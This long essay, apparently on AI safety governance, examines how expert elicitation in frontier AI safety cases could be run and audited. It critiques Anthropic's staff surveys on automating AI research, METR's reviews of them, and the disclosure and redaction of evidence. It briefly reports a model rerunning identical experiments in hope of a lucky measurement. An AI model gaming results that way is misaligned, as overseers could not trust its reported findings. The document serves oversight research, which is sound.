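| It takes the system offline in time | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 0.38 to 0.49 |

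The detection claim should go to the expert panel. But if the developer sets the margins and chooses 0.05 for detection, the range for that claim shrinks to between 0.40 and 0.47. The shutdown claim then looks most important, and no outside expert examines detection. A reviewer should therefore ask who decided which claims went to a panel, and why.

EFSA does not run a full elicitation for every judgement. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018), Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues explain that Working Groups usually prepare EFSA's assessments, and its panels review and adopt them. Specialists in elicitation either join the Working Group or come from EFSA's staff. In *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation (EKE)* (2024), Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez and colleagues report that Working Groups frequently use a "semi-formal" version of the Sheffield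 method, in which their own members act as the experts, so the people who write the assessment also supply the judgements. This saves time, and none of them works for the company under review, but they may share assumptions that an outsider would question.

EFSA has no procedure for checking an elicitation that an applicant has run. Its 2014 guidance is for its own staff, scientific experts and contractors, meaning organisations it has hired or funded. Its later advice on uncertainty, set out in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), is for people contributing to EFSA's own assessments. If a company submitted an estimate from its own expert panel, EFSA's assessors would have to consider the uncertainty in it, as they do for any evidence, but they would have no set list of questions about who led the discussion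 or who paid for it. An AI regulator can copy EFSA's division of labour, but has to look elsewhere for a way to audit a developer's exercise.

### Consultancies in health

Drug companies often hire consultancies to run the elicitations that support their submissions. The consultancy may also build the economic model and write the submission, in which case the facilitator's colleagues know which answers would make the drug look cost-effective. The consultancy also hopes the company will hire it again. But it may have run dozens of elicitations, while the company's own staff may never have run one, and inexperienced facilitators can do a lot of damage even if they are unbiased.

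Reviewers can seldom judge from the records how well the sessions went. Soares and colleagues cite a review by van Hest and colleagues of 25 company submissions to NICE, which found some form of expert elicitation in 23. Experts supplied 173 of the numbers the companies used, through advisory boards, surveys and ad hoc consultations. Only four submissions gave specific detail about the method, such as the questionnaire or a transcript.

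Consultancies have also helped write the advice on good practice. Researchers at the University of York, where the lead author of the Medical Research Council (MRC) protocol works, wrote a practical guide to structured elicitation with staff of Lumanity, one of the consultancies. Bojke and colleagues declared private consulting that included the lead author's work for BresMed, a Sheffield firm that later became part of Lumanity. Lumanity had little reason to propose that companies should stop hiring the facilitator. None of this shows that the guide is biased, and people who run elicitations for a living know which recommendations are practical.

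The main health guidance barely covers the facilitator's independence. NICE's template includes a question about the experts' conflicts of interest but none about the facilitator's. The 2024 task force report by Soares and colleagues for ISPOR, the health economics society, calls for an experienced facilitator when consensus methods are used. It defines experience as training and practice, and includes no test of independence.

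The MRC protocol reduces the problem. By default, experts answer individually and a formula combines their answers with equal weights, so the facilitator has no group view to put into words. Someone still has to prepare the evidence and explain the questions, and the protocol lets the organisers choose that person. A company could therefore follow all three sources and still use a facilitator who relies on it for future work.

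### A peer-review panel that watches from the start

In the US nuclear industry, the company can pay for the elicitation while reviewers follow the work as it happens. To estimate the earthquake hazard at a reactor site, a plant's owner can use a process named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published it in 1997. Two earlier studies of plants in the eastern United States, one for the regulator and one for the industry, had reached very different results, and the committee traced many of the problems to procedure. At the two most demanding of the process's four levels, the owner pays for the study and a standing peer-review panel follows it from the plan to the final report. The panel attends the workshops, comments in writing while the team can still change course, and finally states whether the team followed the process and considered the full range of defensible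 views. It does not run the sessions or choose the numbers. The owner usually pays the panel's members too, so the panel is not fully independent, but an owner would find it awkward to submit a study that the panel had refused to endorse.

### Four arrangements for AI

A government that wants better elicitation in AI safety cases could leave the work with the developer's team, require a paid consultant, send an observer, or run the exercise itself. Nobody has compared all four for frontier AI, so the ratings below are judgements based on food, health and nuclear practice.

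| Who runs it | Cost | Speed | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Lowest | Days or weeks | Nothing need leave the company | Very low |
| Consultant the developer pays | Moderate | Weeks | One more firm sees the evidence | Low, because the firm wants repeat work |
| Developer, with an observer from the regulator | Moderate, with some staff time for the regulator | Slightly slower | The regulator sees what the panel sees | Moderate, if the observer can object |
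| Regulator | Highest | Months | The regulator and its whole panel need access | High |

The developer's own team can sensibly run the elicitation for claims that hardly affect the result, but it is a poor choice for the shutdown claim because employees would have to tell a colleague that their executives might put revenue before safety. EFSA recommends an external Elicitation Group whenever experts need full confidentiality, and they clearly seem to need it here.

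A consultant could offer that confidentiality if the contract stopped the developer from learning who said what. The contract could also require the consultant to file the protocol with the regulator before the first session and to report any changes the developer asked for. The consultant would still want repeat work, but a regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the consultant and billing the developer.

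An observer is useful only with access from the beginning. By the time the experts meet, somebody has already picked the claims, worded the question and written the dossier, so an observer who attends only the final workshop could see a fair discussion that was based on the wrong evidence. A regulator acting as observer could use EFSA's two approval points to examine the choice of claims and then the protocol, and refuse to let the exercise continue until the developer had answered its objections. The industry already has some experience of admitting outsiders, since the evaluation organisation METR has had staff embedded in a developer.

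The observer may also make people more guarded. EFSA points out that experts may hold back if they fear someone will later use their words against them, and an engineer might well fear this with a government official in the room. The observer could attend the briefing and the group discussion but see the private estimates only with the names removed.

If the regulator ran the elicitation itself, it would control everything that a sponsor could otherwise bias. There is a small precedent in health, where researchers on a pilot study for NICE on new ways of paying for antimicrobials used the MRC protocol to question experts individually through a web application, then averaged their answers. The regulator could also contract out some of the work, since EFSA designed the phases of its process so that specialist contractors could take over parts of them.

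The regulator would still depend on the developer for evidence, and a developer that chooses what to hand over controls part of the dossier. The regulator would also need skilled staff. *Training Course on Steering an Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Hart, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2016) describes how EFSA put 73 people, 50 of them its own staff, through a two-day course in 2015. Training on that scale is cheap for a regulator, but facilitators also need substantial practice, according to EFSA's guidance.

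Time is a more serious obstacle. EFSA's hypothetical case takes four months, and its sample invitation asks each expert for a day and a half to judge a single quantity. A Sheffield workshop, which EFSA thinks works best with six to ten experts, would therefore need 9 to 15 days of expert time in total. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, so a regulator that started work when a report came out might finish after the next one had replaced it.

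Experts can judge some claims in advance, though. Whether executives would switch off a profitable system depends more on the company than on the latest model, so a regulator could put that question to a panel once a year and use the answer in every safety case until something important changed. It could send observers to exercises on new models' capabilities, which can't wait, and leave minor claims to the developer. The regulator would have to rank the claims by importance itself, or at least check the borderline cases, because a developer that controls the ranking can classify an awkward claim as minor.

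## How question wording and follow-up change the answers

In early 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. It used their answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. The company wrote the questions, picked the respondents, followed up on their answers and summarised the result. METR later obtained the questions and an account of the follow-up, so outsiders can trace the survey from the questionnaire to the published claim, which is rarely possible.

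### From five to none

Anthropic surveyed its staff because most of its automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.612 on one suite of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the capability. Anthropic called its remaining case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it rested mainly on the survey.

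Respondents judged whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They were to assume improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that helps a model work through long tasks. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted those five people, but not the other eleven. It reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. The report left out the first answers but directed readers to the part of the system card that gave them.

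METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May, one of the Risk Report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original version, which includes a fault the corrections were meant to fix. One of the five people had never directly said that the model fell short, but Anthropic counted them as a no because, it told METR, they were "clearly answering something different".

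| | Already possible | Likely within three months | Unlikely | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| After follow-up, according to METR | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported them | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

This person's only answer to the question was one of the five that Anthropic went back to check. Counting them as a no reversed that answer without their agreement, although Anthropic may have been right about what they meant. METR rated this a significant issue, meaning that it created real uncertainty about a claim but did not change the report's main conclusion.

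### A scale that stopped at 50%

The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. METR rated this a significant issue too, because even 16 sincere answers of "unlikely" would be consistent with any probability between 0% and 50%.

Counting the people above a cut-off can even put groups in the wrong order. The table shows three invented groups of 16.

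| What the 16 people believe | Number above 50% | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| All say 1% | 0 | 1% |
| All say 45% | 0 | 45% |
| Eleven say 2% and five say 60% | 5 | 20% |

The third group looks most worried on Anthropic's scale, but its average probability is less than half that of the second group. A reader who learns only that nobody chose "likely" can't tell the first group from the second.

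Anthropic then rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". The risk can be very low even when a model is fairly likely to have a capability, if that capability would rarely lead to catastrophe. For example, a 40% chance of the capability and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it then causes a catastrophe give an overall risk of 1 in 25,000. But Anthropic based its rating on the model's limited capabilities and didn't estimate how likely the capability would be to cause a catastrophe. It therefore needed strong evidence that the model lacked the capability, and its scale couldn't provide this.

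The questionnaire allowed only for "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but the Risk Report dropped "modest", which also made the result sound stronger. METR called this a minor issue, but better scaffolding can make a large difference. In one test, Opus 4.6 sped up low-level code 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Some respondents thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher with powerful enough scaffolding. It would have been more accurate to say that staff, after follow-up, doubted that modest improvements would be enough.

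METR also objected to what Anthropic was trying to rule out, because progress might speed up enormously without AI fully automating the work. This might happen if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research. The survey could also miss a smaller speed-up. Respondents said the model struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks and didn't understand the organisation's priorities. Those are good reasons not to use it in place of a colleague, but it could still make its users much faster. The median respondent estimated a productivity gain of 100%, although METR's trial with programmers showed how wrong such estimates can be.

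### What staff read before answering

Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's name for its tiers of safeguards, so staff could see from the title that their answers might help move the model into a stricter tier. The opening sentence, in bold, described the survey as one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" that tier.

METR thought the title and the opening sentence might have made employees somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the tier out. METR didn't think telling them the purpose was inappropriate, and the opening mentioned both outcomes. Staff at an AI company would probably have guessed the purpose anyway. Some may have leaned the other way, because they took pride in the model or wanted stricter safeguards.

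The label above the most important question is harder to defend. It said that Anthropic wanted to understand which capabilities of an entry-level researcher "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. An employee who expected to see all of them had to contradict the label before answering. The label could also have directed people's attention to the model's failures, because it prompted them to list what was missing before they judged whether it mattered.

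METR classed the title, the opening and the label together as a minor issue. Every respondent saw the same version, so nobody can tell how many answers they changed. With only 16 respondents, Anthropic could not have measured the effect reliably even by giving half of them a neutral version. If two of eight people answered "likely" under one wording and six of eight under the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. With 100 people per version, even a smaller gap of 30% against 50% would be hard to attribute to chance.

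### Following up with five people

Anthropic had good reason to check whether some of the five had misunderstood the question. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with the model being able to replace a researcher. For instance, they doubted that it could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported very little benefit from using it.

But the same check could have turned up contradictions among the eleven who answered "unlikely". One of the 16 respondents estimated a productivity gain of 700%, and several thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work. The system card doesn't show how these respondents answered, so some of them may have answered "unlikely". If five respondents could misread the threshold as easier than it was, others could have misread it as harder, perhaps by imagining an experienced researcher instead of an entry-level one.

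Correcting mistakes in only one direction can skew a survey's result, as an invented example shows. Suppose four of 16 people believe that the model qualifies and 12 don't. One of the four misreads the question and answers no, and two of the 12 misread it and answer yes. The first count is five yeses, as in Anthropic's survey. If the organiser contacts only those five, the count falls to three, because the two mistaken yeses are corrected but the mistaken no is not. Contacting all 16 people would correct all three mistakes and give the true count of four.

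In this example, everyone replies honestly and nobody feels any pressure. The count is still too low because following up only with the people who said yes can remove a yes but never add one. Anthropic says that some of the five became more doubtful on reflection, but it didn't ask the others to reflect.

Pressure could make the bias worse. METR pointed out that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worried about groupthink and professional or social pressure in a survey in which only 11 of 16 people were initially on one side. Ó hÉigeartaigh said he didn't expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous.

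METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but it had no reason to think they put strong pressure on anyone, and it rated them a minor issue. That rating is reasonable for judging whether the model was dangerous, since METR had other evidence. But the follow-ups changed the survey's result more than anything else Anthropic is known to have done. Without them, the company would have had to explain why five of its 16 respondents thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, or already could.

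### What 16 answers can show

Before the follow-up, five of 16 respondents, or 31%, thought the replacement was likely or already possible. If the 16 had been a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, a 95% confidence interval for the share who would give those answers would run from about 11% to 59%.

After the follow-up, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 people disagreed, but a sample can miss a minority completely. If a share *p* of all staff disagree, the chance that 16 randomly chosen people include none of them is (1 − *p*)^16, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. The published result would be compatible with up to about 17% of staff disagreeing, at the usual 95% level.

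Leaving out the person who never directly answered gives zero of 15 and raises the limit to 18%. Counting that person as a yes gives one of 16 and raises the limit to 26%.

These limits are too optimistic, because Anthropic didn't choose the respondents at random. Earlier surveys had concentrated on "power users", the employees who got the most out of the models. This time the company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It argued that power users' work might be unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people need substantial experience with a model to judge it well. METR shared the concern about experience, and especially doubted that people could judge how much more a model they had hardly used might do with better tools.

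Both groups can give useful answers, but changing who is surveyed makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic noted that estimates of the productivity gain were lower than in surveys of power users. A reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the people surveyed. Some respondents had also used earlier versions of Opus 4.6 instead of the final one.

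The 31% and 17% figures describe how many people hold an opinion, which may be wrong, and not the probability that the model could replace a researcher. If 160 randomly chosen employees had all answered "unlikely", the limit on the share who disagree would fall from 17% to about 2%, but a larger sample wouldn't correct a mistake that most colleagues share. METR rated the sample size a minor issue and the reliance on staff who may be poorly calibrated a significant one.

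### Why METR still agreed

METR found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of other evidence. It had run its own tests of the model. By the time it finished the review, the public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible reports of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of science.

Anthropic also sent METR examples of the model's mistakes, results from an index of its general capabilities and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR found this evidence meaningful but not sufficient on its own. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have classed some of the issues as critical.

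Another point in Anthropic's defence is that it asked about an entry-level job, while the Risk Report claimed that the model could not fully automate research in key fields. A model that can't do the entry-level job can't fully automate research, so a reliable no would have strongly supported the claim. Even if the answer had been yes, the model would still have been far from able to run a research company.

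Anthropic also had less to gain than it might appear from finding that the model had not crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to have certain security measures, which it already had, and to make a case about the dangers of misalignment. Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it wrote a report on those dangers anyway. METR could identify the survey's faults only because Anthropic had published the first answers and shared the questions.

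METR's agreement doesn't vindicate the survey, though, because the months of public use came after Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model. A company that relies on the same kind of survey for its next model will again have to decide before the outside evidence exists.

### A neutral version of the survey

The most useful change would be to ask about something that staff could later observe. Each respondent has to decide what counts as a "drop-in replacement". Anthropic could instead have asked respondents to imagine that two engineers spend three months building tools for the model, which then receives the next ten tasks meant for a new researcher, and to estimate how many it would complete to the expected standard without help. Each respondent could give a range and a probability that the model completes at least nine. Anthropic could then run the trial to learn whether the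 model passed and whose judgement to trust next time.

METR suggested letting people enter any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". This would have shown whether the eleven who answered "unlikely" meant 1% or 45%. But it wouldn't have made them better at judging small probabilities, so a reviewer shouldn't read much into the difference between 0.5% and 1%.

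The heading above the question could just name the capability. METR recommended more neutral wording throughout, a larger sample, and a description of what access participants had to the model and how long they had it. Reporting the answers of power users and other staff separately would also help, since the people who use a model most may be the first to notice that it can do a new job.

To make the follow-up fair, Anthropic could have sent the same clarification of the threshold to all 16 people and invited each to confirm or change their answer, which would have meant contacting 11 more people. Experts in the IDEA protocol get a similar chance to revise their answers. The organiser could also decide in advance which remaining contradictions would trigger a conversation, and apply that rule to everybody. Someone outside the team responsible for the safety decision could hold these conversations.

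The company should then publish the first and final answers side by side. METR proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. Adding the original split of eleven, three and two would show readers how much the answers had changed after follow-up. A large change shows that the question was hard to understand, but it isn't necessarily suspicious, since a badly worded question can cause many misunderstandings.

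Anthropic could also have decided, before seeing any answers, what result would count against it. It had no fixed cut-off for the survey, and said only that it would expect a model over the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of work. Without a set number, it is unclear whether five of 16 counts as "many".

### Anthropic's next survey

In April 2026, while METR was still reviewing the February report, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. This time 18 people took part. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic reported these answers without contacting anyone to clarify them.

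This avoided the one-sided follow-up, but Anthropic added that it suspected the numbers would go down after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had in February. Anthropic was therefore inviting readers to lower the figure based on a conversation that hadn't happened. The February result is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had then spoken only to the people whose answers could lower the figure.

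The share of worried respondents was 28%, close to the 31% in February, but the samples are too small to show that opinion stayed the same. The question may also have differed slightly, since in February people had to choose between "unlikely" and "likely", with the dividing line at 50%.

Anthropic called the results consistent with the model not being a drop-in replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being a drop-in replacement, and he thought they didn't. The strength of this objection depends on how many staff would recognise a model that could do the job. Nobody has measured how often staff would say yes about either kind of model, but suppose 20% would about a model that falls short and 60% would about one that qualifies. If the four answers of 50% count as yeses, five of the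 18 answers were yes, which is about 34 times more likely if the model falls short than if it qualifies. If only 40% would say yes about a model that qualifies, the ratio drops to 1.3, and the survey is almost worthless as evidence.

The survey mattered less to the decision this time. Anthropic based its claim that the model had not crossed the threshold mainly on its experience of using the model every day. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the safety policy, judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others.

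Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 further experiments after optimising some code, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. In another, a user asked it twice to check the facts in a tutorial and still found errors. These are convincing examples of bad research habits, though some human researchers also rerun experiments until they get a result they like. The examples don't show how often the model does good work, because Anthropic had searched internal problem reports for failures that were representative and easy to share.

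Even a flawed survey gives a reviewer more to check than an executive's overall impression. METR could object to the scale, the label and the missing answer because Anthropic had written a questionnaire and counted the replies. If developers respond to such criticism by relying on impressions instead, their safety cases will contain fewer visible mistakes but be no more reliable. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a structured survey whenever staff judgement is the main evidence for a claim.

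Anthropic's conclusion stayed much the same in June, when it judged that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at automated AI research. By August it also had a test of how well models could stand in for its researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on this test, a few points more than Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained.

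## What must be recorded and who may see it

METR caught the miscounted answer in Anthropic's February survey only because the company had kept its records and agreed to share them. A regulator that wants to check elicitations therefore has to tell developers in advance what to record.

### What a reviewer needs

A good record lets someone who wasn't present work out how the experts' answers became the published number. It needs ten items.

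| Item | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|
| Protocol, dated before the first answer | The developer picked whichever method gave the better number |
| Everyone considered and invited, with refusals | A hand-picked panel, or one that the most worried experts declined to join |
| Each expert's interests, including past work for the developer | Panellists who hope to be hired again |
| Evidence dossier, exactly as the experts received it | Awkward evidence left out, or buried in an appendix |
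| Exact questions, with headings and answer options | A leading label, or a scale that can't separate 1% from 49% |
| Each expert's first and final answers | One-sided follow-up, or pressure to agree |
| Reasons for each answer | An estimate based on a factual mistake |
| Dissent that remained at the end | A "consensus" range that leaves out the most worried expert |
| Aggregation rule and the calculation | An arithmetic error, or a result that depends on one seed question |
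| Dated log of every change | A definition that moved after the answers came in |

Some of these items are of little use alone. Suppose expert C in the shutdown example first estimates a 40% chance of meeting the deadline and later revises this to 60%. The two estimates show that C's view changed, but not why. If C's written reason is that the duty engineer can now order a shutdown, the reviewer can ask to see the policy that allows this. But if C wrote only "revised after discussion", the reviewer can't tell whether C learned something or got tired of arguing.

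The log of changes matters because small edits can change an estimate substantially. In the shutdown example, the clock stops when the last customer loses access. If someone changes this to when the executives give the order, the estimated chance of meeting the deadline will rise even though no expert has become more confident in the company. The change might be sensible, but a reviewer should be able to see when it happened and who asked for it.

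Dates matter for the same reason. Medicine offers some evidence of what happens when researchers must commit to a plan in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register their main outcome beforehand, only two did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since the easiest discoveries may already have been made, but it very likely contributed. A developer can commit itself just as easily by sending its protocol to the reviewer before the first session.

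### What existing guidance asks for

No single set of health or food rules covers all ten items.

EFSA comes closest, because its three groups produce the protocol and the report of the results as they go. The guidance also calls for technical documentation of the whole exercise and a summary of how the assessors used the results. The summary is easy to overlook, but it can show, for example, whether an assessor took a panel's careful range of 9 to 36 hours and copied only a single figure of 18 hours into the risk model.

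The forms that come with the Sheffield method, SHELF, record the workshop. The facilitator fills in one form on the context, covering who attended and in what role, their interests, their training, the evidence, and any gaps in the group's expertise. The group works through a second form for each quantity, covering its definition, the plausible range, the experts' individual judgements, the discussion and the agreed distribution. The facilitator completes the forms during the workshop, so nobody has to reconstruct it from memory. But they mostly cover what happens once the workshop starts, so they won't show who turned down an invitation. The facilitator who writes them may also work for the sponsor.

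PBAC's list is for companies reporting an exercise they have already run. Besides the questions about recruitment and payment, PBAC asks what background information the experts received and whether it was consistent with all the evidence in the submission. This is a good question because it prompts the reviewer to compare the dossier with what the company knew. PBAC also asks companies to report the questions, the number of replies to each, whether the experts answered more than once and whether they all agreed. If they didn't, the company has to explain how it settled on a final estimate and how it presented the variation. NICE adapted its list from an earlier version of PBAC's. Neither list would stop a company from choosing its method after seeing the answers.

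The 2024 ISPOR task force report is mainly a guide to choosing a protocol, so its reporting advice is general. It recommends that analysts be open about their methods and justify their choices. This helps a reviewer see why a company preferred, say, Delphi to a workshop, but a company could justify that choice well and still leave out the experts' first answers.

An AI regulator could combine EFSA's sequence of documents, SHELF's practice of recording judgements as they are made, and PBAC's question about the dossier. Asking would not be enough, because drug companies have seldom described their elicitations to NICE in any detail. The regulator would also need to give no weight to any estimate submitted without a record of how it was elicited.

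### Announcing studies before they begin

Even a perfect record of one elicitation doesn't cover the others that the developer ran and dropped. In the example of the twenty experts, a random panel of five typically misses the full group's average by a factor of about 2.4. Suppose a developer draws three such panels, runs each one honestly and submits only the most reassuring. Every item in the submitted record would look fine, including the random draw, but the risk would typically look about half as large as it should (the lowest of three results lies 0.85 standard deviations below the average, and 10^(0.85 × 0.38) ≈ 2.1).

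The European Union has faced the same problem in food safety. A company that wants approval for a pesticide or a food additive pays for the safety studies, and it could once leave out any with unfavourable results. Since March 2021, an amendment to EU food law has required applicants to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of the studies they commission to support an application. The notification gives the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the planned start and finish dates, and EFSA expects to receive it before the study starts. The laboratory must also notify EFSA, so a company could hide a study only if the laboratory failed to report it too.

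An application is invalid if it relies on a study that nobody notified to EFSA, or leaves out one that the company did notify, unless the company has a good reason. The company can apply again after supplying what was missing, but EFSA then waits six months before it begins to check the new application. EFSA publishes the notifications only once an application arrives, so competitors don't learn about products still in development.

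The EU wrote this rule for experiments, and an expert panel would not obviously count as a study, but a regulator could extend the idea to panels. A developer would register the claim, question, method and dates of each elicitation, and the register would stay sealed until the developer published a safety case that relied on that claim. The developer could still drop an exercise for a good reason, such as a question that every expert misunderstood, but it would have to say so.

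The register would work less well than in food safety because an elicitation is much easier to hide. An animal study takes months and involves a laboratory that could get into trouble for concealing it. A developer can poll its staff, or put a question to a language model fifty times, in an afternoon. The register would therefore work best for exercises that involve outsiders. If every invitation had to carry a registration number, an expert who received one without a number would know that something was wrong. A consultant who runs the sessions could have the same duty to notify as a laboratory.

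For internal exercises, a signed statement that the developer has disclosed them all may be the best assurance a regulator can get. NICE requires the company's medical director, or someone equally senior, to sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the clinical trial data needed for the evaluation. The company must also agree to let medicines regulators give NICE the trial data they hold. Neither requirement covers expert panels, so a drug company could presumably run two panels and submit the results of only one. An AI regulator could word its statement more broadly: "We have disclosed every exercise in which we asked people or models to judge this claim." Executives might sign it carelessly, but they would be taking a personal risk, because an employee might remember a survey that the company hadn't disclosed.

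### Protecting the experts

Experts may not want their names attached to their answers, especially if they work for the developer. Roger Cooke usually publishes the experts' names and qualifications but keeps their individual answers for reviewers, so the public doesn't see who said what. Readers can then judge the panel as a whole, and a reviewer can recalculate the result.

Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity in a small group. If a panel includes only one lawyer and an answer cites employment law, people at the company will probably know who wrote it. Reasons are the most revealing part of the record, because people explain their estimates by describing what they have seen. An engineer who mentions waiting two days for the executives to agree would be easy to identify. Someone outside the company could paraphrase the reasons before the developer sees them, though some detail would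 be lost.

Too much anonymity would also hide the bias a reviewer is looking for. Suppose three employees put the chance of a prompt shutdown at 85% and two outsiders put it at 45%. The average is 69%, and a reader who sees only that number, or five unlabelled answers, can't tell that the employees gave the higher estimates. The reviewer should at least know which answers came from people with a stake in the company. The public version could report that employees were more optimistic than outsiders without giving any individual's figure.

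### How NICE handles secrets

Commercial secrecy is a harder problem because the developer decides what is secret and also benefits from the decision. NICE's detailed rules for this start from the position that as much of the evidence as possible should be public. A company may redact confidential prices, for example, or data that could identify a patient, but not the methods of a study or "clinical opinion and assumptions" that have no empirical data behind them.

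If an AI regulator adopted that last rule, a developer could black out figures about its training runs, but it would have to publish how it questioned its experts and what they concluded. It would not always be clear what the developer could black out, because a good reason for an estimate often includes secret data, but publishing a question and sixteen percentages would rarely help a competitor build anything.

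A company that wants confidentiality must also complete a checklist that gives a reason for every item. If the document arrives without a checklist, NICE treats none of it as confidential. When the confidential data are fundamental to the decision, the company must normally at least describe what they show, and for some kinds of data NICE requires the numbers themselves. Members of the committee and the external assessment group who attend the committee meeting see everything, while the clinical and patient experts who attend see everything except certain confidential prices.

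The owner of the data ultimately decides whether to release it. But if someone challenges the secrecy, the owner must defend it publicly and submit evidence, or NICE may conclude that the information is no longer confidential. This is a sensible compromise because the company keeps its veto but has to justify it openly.

An AI regulator should be careful about copying one practice that NICE's rules allow. When a reader could use the exact cost-effectiveness figure to work out another company's secret discount, NICE says only whether the figure is above or below the level at which the treatment may be good value. This works well enough when the figure is far from that level, but it doesn't tell readers when the figure is very close, which is what they would most want to know.

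### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic made a statement of this kind in August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the company's new Risk Report, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. According to the Risk Report, AI had also made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This factor matters because a doubling of the pace of progress is one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

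METR had a private version of the Risk Report, which Brinsa compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

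The public statement truthfully gave Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, which structured elicitation is meant to capture. For example, someone might have a median estimate of 1.8, with quartiles of 1.5 and 2.1. A lognormal curve fitted to those numbers gives about a one in three chance that the true figure is above two. That person could honestly write "not yet by a factor of 2", but few readers would guess that they thought the chance of a figure above two was that high.

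Readers found out about the private wording nearly three months later, on 5 November, when METR published its review of the automated R&D section and its longer assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. In the review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's own position had moved by then. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors got a plainer warning than readers of the August report, although the company also had newer models to consider by then.

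### The missing evidence

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks for its longer assessment, and that METR also interviewed employees. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and hadn't asked to. It takes no payment for such work, though companies give it model access and free usage.

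Much less reached the public. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help competitors speed up their work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, gave a similar explanation and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

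METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, to show readers how much was missing. The table was much like the descriptions that NICE asks for, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. METR also warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions covered some of the most important questions. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research speeding up further, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR's reasons for thinking that AI was now causing most of the acceleration are also missing, according to Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

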